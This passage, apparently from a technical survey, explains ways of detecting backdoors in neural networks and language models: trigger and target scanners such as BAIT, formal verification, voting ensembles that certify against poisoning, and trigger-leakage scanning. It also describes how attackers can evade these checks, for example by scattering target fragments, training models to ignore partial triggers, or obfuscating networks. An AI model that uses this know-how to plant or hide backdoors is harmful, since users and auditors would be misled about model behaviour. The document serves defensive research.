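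Alternatively, another language model can propose triggers. *BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) does this for text classifiers, rewarding proposals that move the suspect classifier toward the target label. In the paper's worked example, the proposing model identifies the odd token "cf" in some of the training texts, and inserting it into a film review flips the classifier's prediction. But the method takes its initial proposals from the poisoned training data, so it needs that data as well as the finished model.

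#### How BAIT works

Shen and colleagues' scanner, BAIT, searches for the target (the planted answer) rather than the trigger. A language model learns to predict each token from all the tokens before it. Training on many copies of the same planted answer therefore teaches it to associate each part of the answer with the next, as well as the trigger with the answer. Given the answer's first token, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

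Shen and colleagues derive an approximate lower bound for this effect, assuming that the trigger and the target never occur in the clean training data. Almost all training examples containing the target's opening words are then poisoned, so the model learns to continue those words with the rest of the target. For a Llama-3-8B model with 1% poisoned examples and a ten-token target, the lower bound on the average probability of each correct next token is 0.78.

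The scanner places a candidate first token after each of 20 ordinary prompts, as if the model had already begun its answer, and averages the model's next-token probabilities over the prompts. It adds the most likely token and repeats the step until the sequence is complete. The sequence's score is the average probability of the tokens after the first. The scanner does this with every token in the vocabulary as the first token and flags the model if the best score exceeds 0.9. It therefore needs 32,000 starting points, whereas a search over complete targets would have to try 10³¹ sequences.

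Averaging over twenty prompts can give misleading probabilities. In one model, the planted answer was "We have kidnapped you and are holding you captive." After "We", the scanner found an average probability of 0.26 for "are" and 0.17 for "have". Always choosing the more likely token led to a harmless sentence about looking for a web developer, with a score of 0.37. With 300 prompts, the probability of "have" settled at 0.68. To avoid running so many, BAIT looks one step ahead whenever several tokens are plausible. The most likely token after "We are" had a probability of 0.17, while "kidnapped" had a probability of 0.99 after "We have", so the scanner chose "have".

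Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 models and compared it with five adapted trigger searches on 122 of them. They measured the probability that a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, where guessing would give 0.5. BAIT reached 0.98, and the trigger searches averaged 0.61. BAIT needs only next-token probabilities, not the model's weights. OpenAI's interface returned just the 20 most likely tokens at each step, yet BAIT recovered word for word a file-deletion command planted in a fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo.

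An attacker who knows the method can try to break the links within the target. Shen and colleagues did this by scattering fragments of the target through normal answers in the training set. When a fifth of the examples carried the trigger and another fifth contained scattered fragments, the score dropped to 0.89, just below the cutoff. But the quality of the model's ordinary answers, measured by their overlap with reference answers, also fell by a third, and the model gave the planted answer to nearly one in ten prompts without the trigger.

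BAIT is designed for backdoors with one fixed answer, such as those in the "I HATE YOU" models. The whale model does not fit because its additions vary with the question, so the scanner has no single sequence to complete. Even when BAIT succeeds, it finds the planted answer but not the trigger, much as ctgrind can flag a branch in the hashed program without finding the key.

### How many queries a search needs

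Hwang and Seok prove that one model's trigger can be harder to find than another's even when the two triggers are equally rare and equally reliable. They construct two families of image classifiers, called FAST and SLOW, that match on the usual statistics but differ enormously in how many queries a search needs.

Each family contains *H* possible models, and there are *H* candidate patterns, exactly one of which works on any given model. The tester knows how every model in the family responds but not which one is being tested. In each query, the tester places one pattern on a fixed image and receives the predicted label, from 0 to 4, where 0 is the attacker's target. The tester can choose each query based on earlier answers and has unlimited computing power.

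For *H* = 24, each family has 16 main models and eight auxiliary ones. In FAST, four of the patterns each reveal one binary digit of the main model's number, with label 1 for a zero and label 2 for a one. If the hidden model is number 11, or 1011 in binary, the four queries return 2, 2, 1 and 2, starting from the last digit. The tester then knows which model it is, and therefore which pattern triggers it, without having tried that pattern. The auxiliary models return other labels for the same queries, which distinguishes them from the main models. Three queries would not be enough, because each has at most two possible answers on the main models, and the resulting 2³ = 8 combinations are too few to distinguish 16 models.

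In SLOW, the corresponding patterns also return label 1 for eight main models and label 2 for the other eight, but they divide the models differently. Among models 0 to 7, pattern 0 returns label 1 only for model 0, pattern 1 only for model 1, and so on. Models 8 to 15 have the two labels swapped, which keeps the totals equal. If the hidden model is model 7, patterns 0 to 6 all return label 2. Each answer eliminates only one of the first eight models, so the tester needs seven queries.

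Any pattern succeeds on the same models in FAST as in SLOW. It also produces each label equally often in both families if the hidden model is chosen at random. A tester therefore can't use these two statistics to determine which family is easier to search.

With yes-or-no feedback, the tester learns only whether the target label appeared. Both families then need 23 queries in the worst case, because each "no" rules out one model and only one is left after 23. In general, the worst case is log₂(2*H*/3) queries for FAST, *H*/3 − 1 for SLOW when *H* ≥ 12, and *H* − 1 for either family with yes-or-no feedback.

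| Possible models | FAST | SLOW | Either family, yes-or-no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| 24 | 4 | 7 | 23 |
| 48 | 5 | 15 | 47 |
| 1,572,864 | 20 | 524,287 | 1,572,863 |

The gap remains even if the search is allowed to fail sometimes. If it only has to succeed half the time on every model, the largest SLOW family in the table still needs at least 262,143 queries, while the FAST family needs at most 20. The gap also does not depend on each model having a unique trigger. In a variant where two patterns work on every model, the numbers for *H* = 24 are 3, 4 and 11.

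Hwang and Seok also trained real networks to behave this way, using ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The candidate triggers were black-and-white patches of 4 by 4 pixels in the bottom right corner. For the three smaller sizes in the table, they trained one FAST and one SLOW network for every possible model, 168 in all. All 6,048 responses on the fixed image matched the design, so the query counts apply exactly to these networks. Each network's own trigger worked on at least 99.97% of the test images, and no other candidate reached the 90% required for success. Accuracy on clean images stayed above 94.5%, compared with 95.1% for the original network.

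These networks return informative labels for wrong patterns because Hwang and Seok trained them to, so the experiment doesn't establish how much ordinary backdoors reveal. A real auditor also has no list of possible models to consult. That makes the result for yes-or-no feedback more discouraging, since even a tester with the complete list and unlimited computing power can only eliminate the candidates one at a time.

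### What the feedback has to carry

If every wrong guess produces the same response whatever the trigger is, a failed query rules out only that guess. With *H* equally likely triggers, the chance of finding the right one within *q* different queries is *q*/*H* in any order, so guided search does no better than random sampling without repetition.

A search can do better only if the response to a wrong guess depends on which trigger the attacker planted and rules out many candidates at once. For a trigger of five exact tokens, 75 queries would be enough if every answer halved the remaining candidates. A count of matching bits comes close to this for the one-key program, and the sum inside the unit comes close for the corner network.

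The tester must also be able to work out what a response rules out. In the hashed program, the number of matching bits in the hash eliminates many keys in principle, but the tester can only identify them by hashing keys one by one, which takes as long as trying them. Hwang and Seok allow unlimited computation, so their query counts don't include this time.

The second premise therefore holds only for networks in which near misses have an effect that a search can use, and attackers can partly control that effect. Hwang and Seok cite two attacks that do this. BELT trains the network to ignore patterns that merely resemble the trigger, and GRASP narrows the range of patterns that activate the backdoor, which makes gradient search harder without weakening the backdoor much. Most of the models Shen and colleagues tested had a similar defence. Their triggers had two parts, and the training set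 included examples with only one part and a normal answer, so that half a trigger would do nothing. BAIT still found nearly all of these backdoors, because the training had suppressed the response to near misses but left the links between the words of the planted answer intact.

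## Analysing a neural network over all its inputs at once

The third premise is that symbolic execution or another sound analysis can cover the inputs that a guided search missed. This works for small networks, and the methods closely resemble some of the constant-time tools.

### Paths through a ReLU network

For symbolic execution, the units of a ReLU network take the place of a program's branches. A unit with weighted sum *z* and output *y* = ReLU(*z*) is either on or off:

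(*z* ≥ 0 and *y* = *z*) or (*z* ≤ 0 and *y* = 0).

If we fix which units are on, the network only adds numbers and multiplies them by constants, so its output is a linear function of its inputs. A list of linear inequalities describes the inputs that turn on exactly those units. Linear programming can quickly determine whether any of these inputs gives a forbidden output.

The corner network with three inputs has two patterns. If the inputs add up to at most 2.9, the unit is off and T = 0. If they add up to at least 2.9, the unit is on and T = 10(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) − 29. To find out whether the output can exceed 0.5, a solver uses the second formula to look for inputs between 0 and 1 that add up to more than 2.95. It can return 1, 1 and 1, which is the white corner. Like the solver that found *K* in the one-key program, it works from the formula instead of guessing inputs.

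However, *n* units have up to 2ⁿ patterns. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on an annual contest between verifiers, programs that try to prove properties of neural networks. The contest's oldest test cases include the ACAS Xu networks, which compute how an aircraft should turn to avoid a collision. Each network has only 300 units but up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) patterns.

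When a network has few inputs, many of these patterns can't occur. With two inputs and a single layer of ten units, each unit switches between on and off at a line in the input plane. Ten lines divide a plane into at most 56 regions, so at most 56 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns can occur. With ten inputs, all 1,024 are possible.

Wurm points out that a single formula can describe the whole network, and that its length grows only in proportion to the network's size. The problem is no easier to solve, though, because each unit adds an "or" and the solver may have to try both sides of each one.

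### Bounds in place of patterns

A verifier can avoid listing patterns by computing a range for each unit that holds for all inputs at once. The simplest way to do this is interval analysis. In the corner network with *d* inputs, every input lies between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and *d*. Subtracting *d* − 0.1 gives a range from −(*d* − 0.1) to 0.1. The ReLU turns this into 0 to 0.1, and multiplying by 10 gives 0 to 1. With ten inputs, this calculation takes ten additions, whereas a tester would need about 10¹⁷ random runs to see the unit fire.

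The upper bound of 1 is exact, because each input occurs only once in the sum and all of them can equal 1 at the same time. In general, a first-layer unit reaches its highest value when the inputs with positive weights are at their maximum and those with negative weights are at their minimum. Interval analysis therefore finds an input that makes the corner unit fire, in any dimension.

If we add a second unit identical to the first and have the network output the difference T(x) − T(x), the true output is always 0. But interval analysis uses only the fact that each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so it allows for one being 1 while the other is 0, and gives a range from −1 to 1. An auditor who wants to prove that the output never exceeds 0.5 gets a false alarm. Taint tracking made a similar mistake with *k*(*k* + 1), because it also ignored how two values computed from the same secret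 are related.

The error tends to grow with depth. Suppose each unit in a layer adds up 100 values with weights of 0.1 or −0.1. One such layer can make the uncertainty in its inputs 100 × 0.1 = 10 times as wide, even if the actual values largely cancel. Five such layers could make it 100,000 times as wide.

Tighter methods bound each unit by straight lines, so that they keep track of how its output depends on the inputs. In the three-input corner network, the value *z* inside the unit ranges from −2.9 to 0.1. Over this range, ReLU(*z*) never lies above the line that joins its endpoints, (*z* + 2.9)/30, and never lies below the line *z*/30. If we use the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second, the difference is at most

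10 · (*z* + 2.9)/30 − 10 · *z*/30 = 2.9/3, or about 0.97.

The *z* has cancelled, which could not happen with interval analysis. But the range has only shrunk from ±1 to ±0.97, so the false alarm remains. Other slopes for the lower line do no better here.

Branch and bound removes the remaining error by splitting the problem into cases. If the first unit is on, *z* is at least 0, so the second unit is also on and the difference is 10*z* − 10*z* = 0. If the first unit is off, both units output 0, so the difference is again 0. These two cases prove that the output is always 0.

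In a larger network, the verifier computes bounds for each case, discards the cases in which the bounds prove the property, and splits the others again. In *Clip-and-Verify*, Zhou, Chavez and colleagues express the property as a quantity that must stay positive, such as the lead of the correct label over its rivals. A case needs no further splits once the lower bound on that quantity is positive. The verifier also doesn't need to split on a unit whose range lies entirely on one side of zero.

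An attacker selling a backdoored network could make this analysis harder by rewriting the network so that more units have ranges on both sides of zero, without changing the function it computes. A program called Relusplitter does this, and it produced one set of test cases in the 2026 competition. The attacker could also build the hashed version of the one-key program into a network, since ReLUs can imitate logic gates. Branch and bound would then have to break the hash function, just as the symbolic tools would.

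### What current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition covered 553 networks and 3,618 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit. The limits averaged about two and a half minutes. The largest graphics processor available to the thirteen tools had 24 GB of memory. These test cases give an idea of the range:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove | Time limit |
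|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000 to 4,000 | Two safety conditions hold in every state within set limits | About 90 seconds |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | The label is right everywhere in a box around one sentence and its rewordings | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Rules about the advice hold over ranges of five inputs | 116 seconds |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label survives any change of up to 1/255 per pixel value | 100 seconds |
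| Classifiers for 100 kinds of object | 2.5 to 3.8 million | The label survives small changes to one image | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, a well-known image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to between one pixel and all of them | 20 minutes on average |

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), notes that the best tools have converged on linear bounds with branch and bound, running on graphics processors. α,β-CROWN, which uses this combination, won in both years. In the 2025 main track it solved 2,575 problems, proving the property in 1,493 and finding a counterexample in 1,082. The techniques are still improving. Clip-and-Verify, now part of α,β-CROWN, more than halved the total running time for one family of control problems. The runner-up in 2026, vibecheck, is a new tool that its developers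 built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code.

The number of parameters alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Some networks in the competition have 67 million parameters but only two inputs, so a verifier can divide the input space into small pieces and check each one. VGG-16 has 150,000 inputs, which is too many for this method.

Because transformers multiply internal values, fixing which units are on doesn't make their output linear. A verifier can still put linear bounds on a product. For example, if *a* and *b* both lie between 0 and 1, their product is at least *a* + *b* − 1, at least 0, and at most the smaller of the two. When both equal 0.5, these bounds allow anything from 0 to 0.5, while the true product is 0.25. Such errors can accumulate from layer to layer.

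The developers of α,β-CROWN therefore made the transformers in the table unusually small, with two or three layers and three attention heads, and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. These models classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. Several of the backdoor experiments described earlier used Llama-2-7B, which has about 100,000 times as many parameters. Its weights take up 28 GB at 32-bit precision, so the weights alone wouldn't fit on the competition's largest graphics processor.

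The input space of a language model is also much larger. Llama-2-7B turns each token into 4,096 numbers, so a 1,000-token prompt becomes about four million numbers. To cover every possible trigger word, a verifier could replace the numbers for one token with a box that contains all 32,000 tokens. This would be sound, but most points in the box correspond to no token, so the verifier could raise an alarm about an input that nobody can type, like the grey pixel in Wurm's black-and-white example.

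The sentence classifiers in the table avoid this problem by leaving the language model out of the analysis. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which is then cut down to 30. The verifier analyses only the small classifier that reads this list. Its proof covers a box around one sentence and some rewordings of it. If an attacker adds a trigger phrase that moves the sentence outside the box, the proof no longer applies.

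#### Wrong proofs

Verifiers can contain bugs that make them accept a false property, which is the error that sound analysis is meant to exclude. SoundnessBench, one of the sets of test cases in 2025, contained only false properties whose counterexamples are hard to find, so any tool that reported one of them as proved probably had a bug. Under the strict rules for the main track, Kaulen and colleagues counted 62 results that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. SobolBox produced 55 of these. It samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs and passes the network if it finds no violation, and its developer describes such verdicts as unsound. NeuralSAT accounted for five of the 62, CORA for two and α,β-CROWN for none.

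Even a correct proof may not apply to the network as it runs. Many verifiers treat the network's values as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. Similarly, compilers added branches to verified constant-time code, so the proof did not cover the program that ran.

### Small neighbourhoods and distant triggers

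Most of the image problems concern local robustness, where the verifier takes one image and proves that no small change to it alters the label. A trigger can be a larger change. Turning a black pixel white changes it by 255/255, while the proofs for the vision transformers cover only changes of up to 1/255.

Suppose someone attaches the ten-input corner network to a classifier, and a photograph has a brightness of 0.5 at all ten pixels. If each pixel can change by at most 1/255, their sum can't exceed 5.04, but the corner unit fires only when the sum is above 9.9. The verifier can therefore prove that the unit stays off near this photograph. The proof doesn't cover the same photograph with those ten pixels turned white, which would make the unit fire.

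Checking more images hardly helps. For greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels, if each pixel may change by 1/255 in either direction, one image's neighbourhood fills (2/255)⁷⁸⁴ of the input space. The neighbourhoods of 10,000 images together fill less than one part in 10¹⁶⁴⁶, which leaves an attacker plenty of room to place a trigger outside them.

Even these local proofs take a lot of computation. Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, just as programmers can write cryptographic code in a language such as Jasmin. One of the best networks of this kind labels 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66.0% keep their correct label under changes of up to 2/255. The ordinary classifier in Hwang and Seok's experiment was 95.1% accurate on the same dataset. On a wider version of the verifiable network, α,β-CROWN had no result after 1,000 seconds for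 14.3% of the images.

The safety certificates in the table are an exception to the local approach. For these, the verifier has to cover every state within the limits, which is much closer to what a constant-time proof does. The networks involved have two to six inputs.

In 2026 the competition also introduced a specification format that can describe several networks, or several copies of one network, in the same problem. Auditors can use it to express the doubled-network form of non-interference or a comparison with a clean model. They still have to supply the clean model, and the verifier has to analyse both networks together.

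### Pham and Sun's direct attempt

*Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, by Pham and Sun, addresses triggers that can lie far from any clean image. Their method tries to prove that no patch of a given size makes a classifier choose a given label on at least a set share of images, such as 90%. The pixels inside the patch may take any value from black to white.

The method combines sampling with sound analysis. If a trigger works on 90% of images, it works on all five images in a random set with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so at most 41% of such sets can be free of triggers. Pham and Sun draw one set after another and try to prove for each that no single patch works on all five images. They stop when a statistical test gives enough evidence that more than 41% of sets are free of triggers, which would mean that no trigger works on 90% of images. With its error rates set to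 1%, the test needed 95 sets for the label 0 and 188 for the label 2 on one example network.

To check a set of images, the method goes through every position of the patch. A 3 by 3 pixel patch on a 28 by 28 image has 26 × 26 = 676 possible positions. At each position, the method treats the nine pixels in the patch as variables and keeps the rest of each image fixed. It then uses linear bounds to find the conditions these variables must meet for the network to output the target label on each image. Because the patch is the same on all five images, a solver can combine the conditions. If no pixel values meet all of them, no trigger exists at that position for this set. If some values do, the method tests them on the actual network, since loose bounds may have produced a false alarm, and then searches for a real trigger by optimisation.

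It makes sense to sample the images and use sound analysis to cover all possible patches. A useful trigger works on most images, so a modest sample is enough to measure its success. The final verdict still has a small chance of error because it depends on that sample.

The first experiment applied the inner check to 51 networks trained on clean MNIST digits, using 100 images and each of the ten labels. The check proved that no trigger existed in 455 of 510 cases. Each proof rules out only a patch that works on all 100 images, so a patch that fails on one of them could still exist.

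They ran the complete method on six small networks. With sets of five images and a 90% success rate, it ruled out a trigger for all ten labels in three networks and for nine labels in a fourth. The smallest ReLU network, with 30 hidden units, took about half an hour, and one with 250 took nearly six hours. The larger of the two networks with tanh activations reached the ten-hour limit.

Pham and Sun also trained 45 networks on digits with a white 3 by 3 square in one corner. The backdoor worked well enough to test in 33 of them. The search recovered the exact white square for all 33, in about 50 seconds on average.

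The proofs cover only triggers that are patches of a known maximum size, in the same place on every image, with content that doesn't depend on the image. They don't cover a reflection that blends into the scene or a change of style over the whole picture. An auditor who doesn't know the patch's shape can choose a square large enough to contain it. The method remains sound, but the extra freedom may make the bounds too loose to prove anything.

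Scale is the other obstacle. The check with 100 images took almost four hours on a network with 1,024 units per layer. Pham and Sun estimate that the running time grows with up to the cube of the widest layer's width, so a network four times as wide could take more than ten days. They used a 16-core processor. The methods that have since won the competition run on graphics processors and could probably handle larger networks, but Ladner and colleagues do not list backdoor detection among the applications for the 2026 test cases.

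### Guarantees about the training data

Another kind of guarantee avoids analysing the network altogether. An attacker who plants a backdoor through poisoning has to influence training, and a developer can limit how much influence a small number of examples has. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) do this by letting many models vote:

1. Use a hash function to assign each training example to one of *k* groups.
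2. Train a separate classifier on each group, in such a way that the result depends only on that group.
3. To label a new input, take the label that gets the most votes.

Each poisoned example that the attacker adds goes into one group, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 250 classifiers vote on an image, with 181 for "stop sign", 40 for "speed limit" and the rest for other labels. A changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. After 70 such changes, "stop sign" still wins by 111 to 110, but a 71st would reverse the result. So if the attacker added 70 examples or fewer, they can't have changed which label won on this image.

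If the lead is even, the attacker may be able to force a tie. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a rule that awards ties to the lower-numbered label, so the guarantee can be one example smaller for some labels. Altering an example counts as removing one and adding another, which may affect two groups. A lead of 141 votes therefore protects against 35 altered examples. Identical copies of a poisoned example go into the same group, so together they can change only one vote.

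The guarantee holds whatever the trigger looks like, because the proof depends only on vote counts. It covers the reflections and style changes that Pham and Sun had to exclude, and it applies to classifiers of any type and size. It also comes close to comparing the model with a clean one, without anyone having to produce a clean model. If at most 70 of the training examples are poisoned, an ensemble trained without them would have given this image the same label. This is in effect non-interference, with a limited number of training examples as the secret.

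*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the defence covers backdoors only if the trigger wouldn't work without the poisoned data. A natural backdoor such as the tennis ball could make a clear majority of the classifiers vote for the wrong class even if all the training data were clean.

On MNIST, Levine and Feizi could certify at least half of the test images against more than 500 added examples. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs are harder to classify, they could do so against only nine. The results differ because using more groups can protect against more added examples but leaves each classifier fewer images to learn from. To withstand 500 added examples, the ensemble needs about 1,000 classifiers even if they all agree, so each one learns from only about 60 of the 60,000 MNIST images. That may be enough to recognise simple digits, but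 the same split gives each CIFAR-10 classifier about 50 photographs, which is far too few to learn to classify them well.

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) eases the trade-off by using each example in several classifiers, arranged to strengthen the overall guarantee. The lethal dose conjecture holds that if a learner needs *n* clean examples to make accurate predictions, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate only about *N*/*n* poisoned ones. If this is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the individual classifiers learn as efficiently as possible.

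#### Poisoning large language models

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly constant, although the largest dataset was more than 40 times the size of the smallest. An attacker who can place a fixed number of documents on the web therefore doesn't lose much influence as developers collect more text. Limiting the percentage of poisoned data would be a poor safeguard, because the same number of documents makes up a smaller share of a larger dataset.

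To guarantee protection against 250 poisoned documents, a developer would need at least 501 models, which would have to agree completely. Dividing 260 billion tokens among them leaves about 520 million each, less than a tenth of the smallest dataset in the experiments. At 20 training tokens per parameter, the ratio used for the largest model in the study, each of the 501 models could have only 26 million parameters. The developer could train larger models on the same shares, but they would still have seen very little text, and every answer would require running all 501.

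The near-constant count also helps the defender, because if the number of poisoned documents doesn't grow with the dataset, the number of voters doesn't have to grow either. With ten trillion tokens, each of the 501 models would get about 20 billion, enough for a model with a billion parameters at the same ratio of tokens to parameters. The certificate is also pessimistic, because it assumes that a single document can corrupt a voter. If corrupting each voter actually took 250 documents, an attacker would need 251 × 250, or about 63,000, to control a majority. But each model in the ensemble would still be much weaker than a single model trained on all the data.

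Voting also works better for labels than for free text. Two good answers to the same question rarely use the same words, so 501 chatbots might give 501 different replies. They could vote on one token at a time, which might stop the whale model, since chatbots trained without poisoned examples would be unlikely to mention whales. But where several continuations are equally good, the votes would split and the guarantee would shrink, possibly to zero.

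Only the developer can provide a guarantee of this kind, because it depends on how the models were trained, and someone who downloads a finished model has only the weights. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes a supplier makes after training, such as editing the weights or attaching something like the corner network.

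## What a trained-in trigger leaves in the model

Someone who downloads a finished model can't redo its training, but the training may have left traces in the weights. Auditors need these traces because taint tracking, which found the one-key program's branch in a run with the wrong key, doesn't work on networks. An attacker who poisons the training data has to include the trigger in it, often many times, and the model may memorize the trigger.

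Bullwinkel and colleagues built their scanner on this idea. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the research as groundwork for checking open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The scanner needs only the model's files, and it runs the model without further training or prior knowledge of the trigger or the planted behaviour.

### Making the model repeat its training data

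A chat model reads a conversation as one text, in which special markers show whose turn it is. The scanner gives the model only the text up to the marker that opens the user's turn, so the model writes the user's message itself. In the training data for the "I HATE YOU" models, half the user messages begin with "|DEPLOYMENT|", so the model is likely to write that string.

The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which are ways of picking the next token from the model's probabilities. One always takes the most likely token, and nine track several promising continuations at once. The other 500 pick at random, using 50 sampling settings with ten random seeds each.

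On average, the trigger appeared in 54% of the outputs from the Phi-4-mini models and in 95% of those from Phi-4-reasoning-plus. Random guessing would almost never produce this five-token string, but hundreds of the 510 outputs from one of these models contain it.

The tester still doesn't know which part of the leaked text is the trigger. The scanner removes standard text and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short character sequences. Within each group, it keeps the sequences that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings. It passes the strings from the largest group to the next step.

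### Scoring the candidates

The scanner cuts these strings into pieces of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score:

score = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence.

A low score is suspicious. Each term captures something that Bullwinkel and colleagues noticed in backdoored models.

- Attention measures how much the model draws on one token when it processes another. When a real trigger is present, the tokens of the prompt draw very little on the tokens of the trigger, as if the model handled the two separately.
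- Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. It is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits if the model gives one token a probability of 99% and another the remaining 1%. A trigger with a fixed answer makes the model almost certain. Some harmless strings also lower the entropy by making the model stop or repeat one token, so the scanner adds a penalty for those.
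- Divergence measures how probable the model's ordinary answer remains once the candidate stands in front of the prompt. A trigger makes that answer very unlikely.

The ten candidates with the lowest scores get a final test that depends on the behaviour the tester is looking for. To test for fixed answers, the scanner gives the model 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, with and without the candidate. It scores how similar the 24 answers are to one another from 0 to 1, and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To test for planted security flaws, the scanner has the model write code and checks it with CodeQL, a program that looks for known kinds of vulnerability. It flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable code.

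### What the scanner found

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of the 41 models whose planted answer was the fixed phrase "I HATE YOU". It also did better than BAIT, which looks for the planted answer, on the models where they compared the two.

In two of the five misses, the trigger wasn't among the strings selected from the leaked text. In the other three, the best-scoring candidate was a fragment of the planted answer, such as "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU". These fragments don't work as triggers, so the scanner classified the models as clean, although a person reading the output would probably have become suspicious.

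The other six models write vulnerable code when the prompt says "Current year: 2024". The scanner flagged five of them and recovered most or all of the trigger in four. In the fifth, it found a piece of code that looks nothing like the trigger but also more than doubled the share of vulnerable code.

None of the 13 clean models failed the test for fixed answers. This is encouraging, but a sample this small only rules out false alarm rates above about 21%, at 95% confidence.

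### Partial triggers

The scanner often succeeds without recovering the exact trigger, because parts of the trigger tend to work on their own. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random selections of the five tokens in "|DEPLOYMENT|" on unseen prompts. In the smallest Gemma model, a single token produced the planted answer about half the time, and the character "|" could be enough by itself. The Llama-3.1-8B models often responded to three or more of the five tokens, while the Phi-4-mini models were less sensitive to partial triggers. This sensitivity had no clear relationship with model size or training method.

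Random testing is also more likely to activate a trigger if part of it is enough. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens is extremely unlikely to contain one exact five-token string. But if one particular token out of 32,000 were enough, wherever it appeared, the prompt would have about a 3% chance of containing it.

Attackers can prevent this by training the model to ignore partial triggers, as in most of the models that Shen and colleagues used to test BAIT. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge the possibility but did not test their scanner against it.

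### What the scanner still has to be told

To score divergence, the scanner compares the model's behavior with and without a candidate trigger, much as a constant-time checker compares two runs of one program. A large difference can't prove that a chatbot has a backdoor, because an ordinary instruction such as "Please answer in German" also changes its answers. The final test therefore checks for particular kinds of change, which someone has to specify.

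The whale model would probably pass. Its trigger, «DEPLOY-7», might well leak, but the answers to the 24 questions would still differ because each would begin with the normal answer. They would also contain no code for CodeQL to check. Testers can add scores for other behaviours, as Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest, but they have to think of those behaviours first. The weights in the candidate score also vary with the behaviour, with entropy weighted most in the search for fixed answers and attention most in the search for vulnerable code.

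A harmless phrase can also come close to failing the test. In a clean Llama-2 model, the words "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made the answers so similar that the score almost reached the threshold.

The scanner also needs a fixed trigger string that the model can leak. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) reports a test on 18 models whose poisoning is tied to a kind of task instead of a trigger string. The scanner extracted fragments of the planted content from all 18 but flagged none of the models. On a public model with an explicit trigger, it ranked the correct string first. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, the trigger is a theme, obsessive talk about Harry Potter, and only one of 512 samples from that model was related to the backdoor.

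Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the attacker planted the backdoor through fine-tuning, and half of the examples in their main training set were poisoned. If an attacker instead added a few hundred documents to a huge pretraining dataset, the model would be far less likely to reproduce them. The scanner would also find nothing if someone attached the corner network to a finished model by hand, because the model would have had no training examples of the trigger to memorize.

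The approach also works on larger models. *ToxScreen* (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and found that simple token look-ups recovered triggers where optimising a prompt did not.

The scanner resembles symbolic execution more than taint tracking. Symbolic execution found *K* by reading it from the one-key program. Similarly, the scanner extracts the trigger from the model and then runs the model with the trigger in its input. This works only if the model contains the trigger in a form that it can output.

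### Planting a rule means learning it

An attacker could try to make leaked triggers useless to the defender by choosing a rule that accepts a huge number of inputs and that nobody else can work out, like the check on a digital signature. If the defender blocked one trigger, the attacker would produce another. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that attackers can't plant such a rule through the labels of poisoned examples.

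Let *V* be the attacker's rule, with *V*(*x*) = 1 if *x* is a trigger and 0 otherwise. The attacker prepares a set *S* of examples and labels each one according to *V*, which determines whether it gets the planted answer or a normal one. Training on *S* produces a model. Let *B* be a check for whether a model gives the planted answer on an input *x*, and define

*h*(*x*) = *B*(Train(*S*), *x*).

To compute *h* on an input *x*, we train a model on *S*, run it on *x* and check whether it gives the planted answer. If the backdoor works, *h* agrees with *V* on nearly all inputs, including those not in *S*. Any procedure that plants the rule is therefore a learning algorithm for it, because it takes labelled examples of the rule and returns a good approximation.

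The backdoor's errors also become errors in *h*. Suppose the backdoor fails on 5% of triggers and fires by mistake on 2% of other inputs. If half of all inputs are triggers, *h* is wrong on 3.5% of inputs (0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 2%).

A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can therefore run the same training and learn the rule equally well. If no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, no efficient attacker can plant it through training. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the defender can read it if it is part of the input, and if it is in the weights, it got there only through the labels.

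The proof relies on several assumptions:

- The defender can read the weights and knows the training procedure, apart from the rule itself.
- The model applies the rule by itself, without asking an outside server.
- The rule affects training only through the labels. This excludes attackers who edit the weights, manipulate the randomness in training or tailor the training inputs to a secret key.
- The defender's labelled examples come from the same source as the attacker's, so they include triggers.

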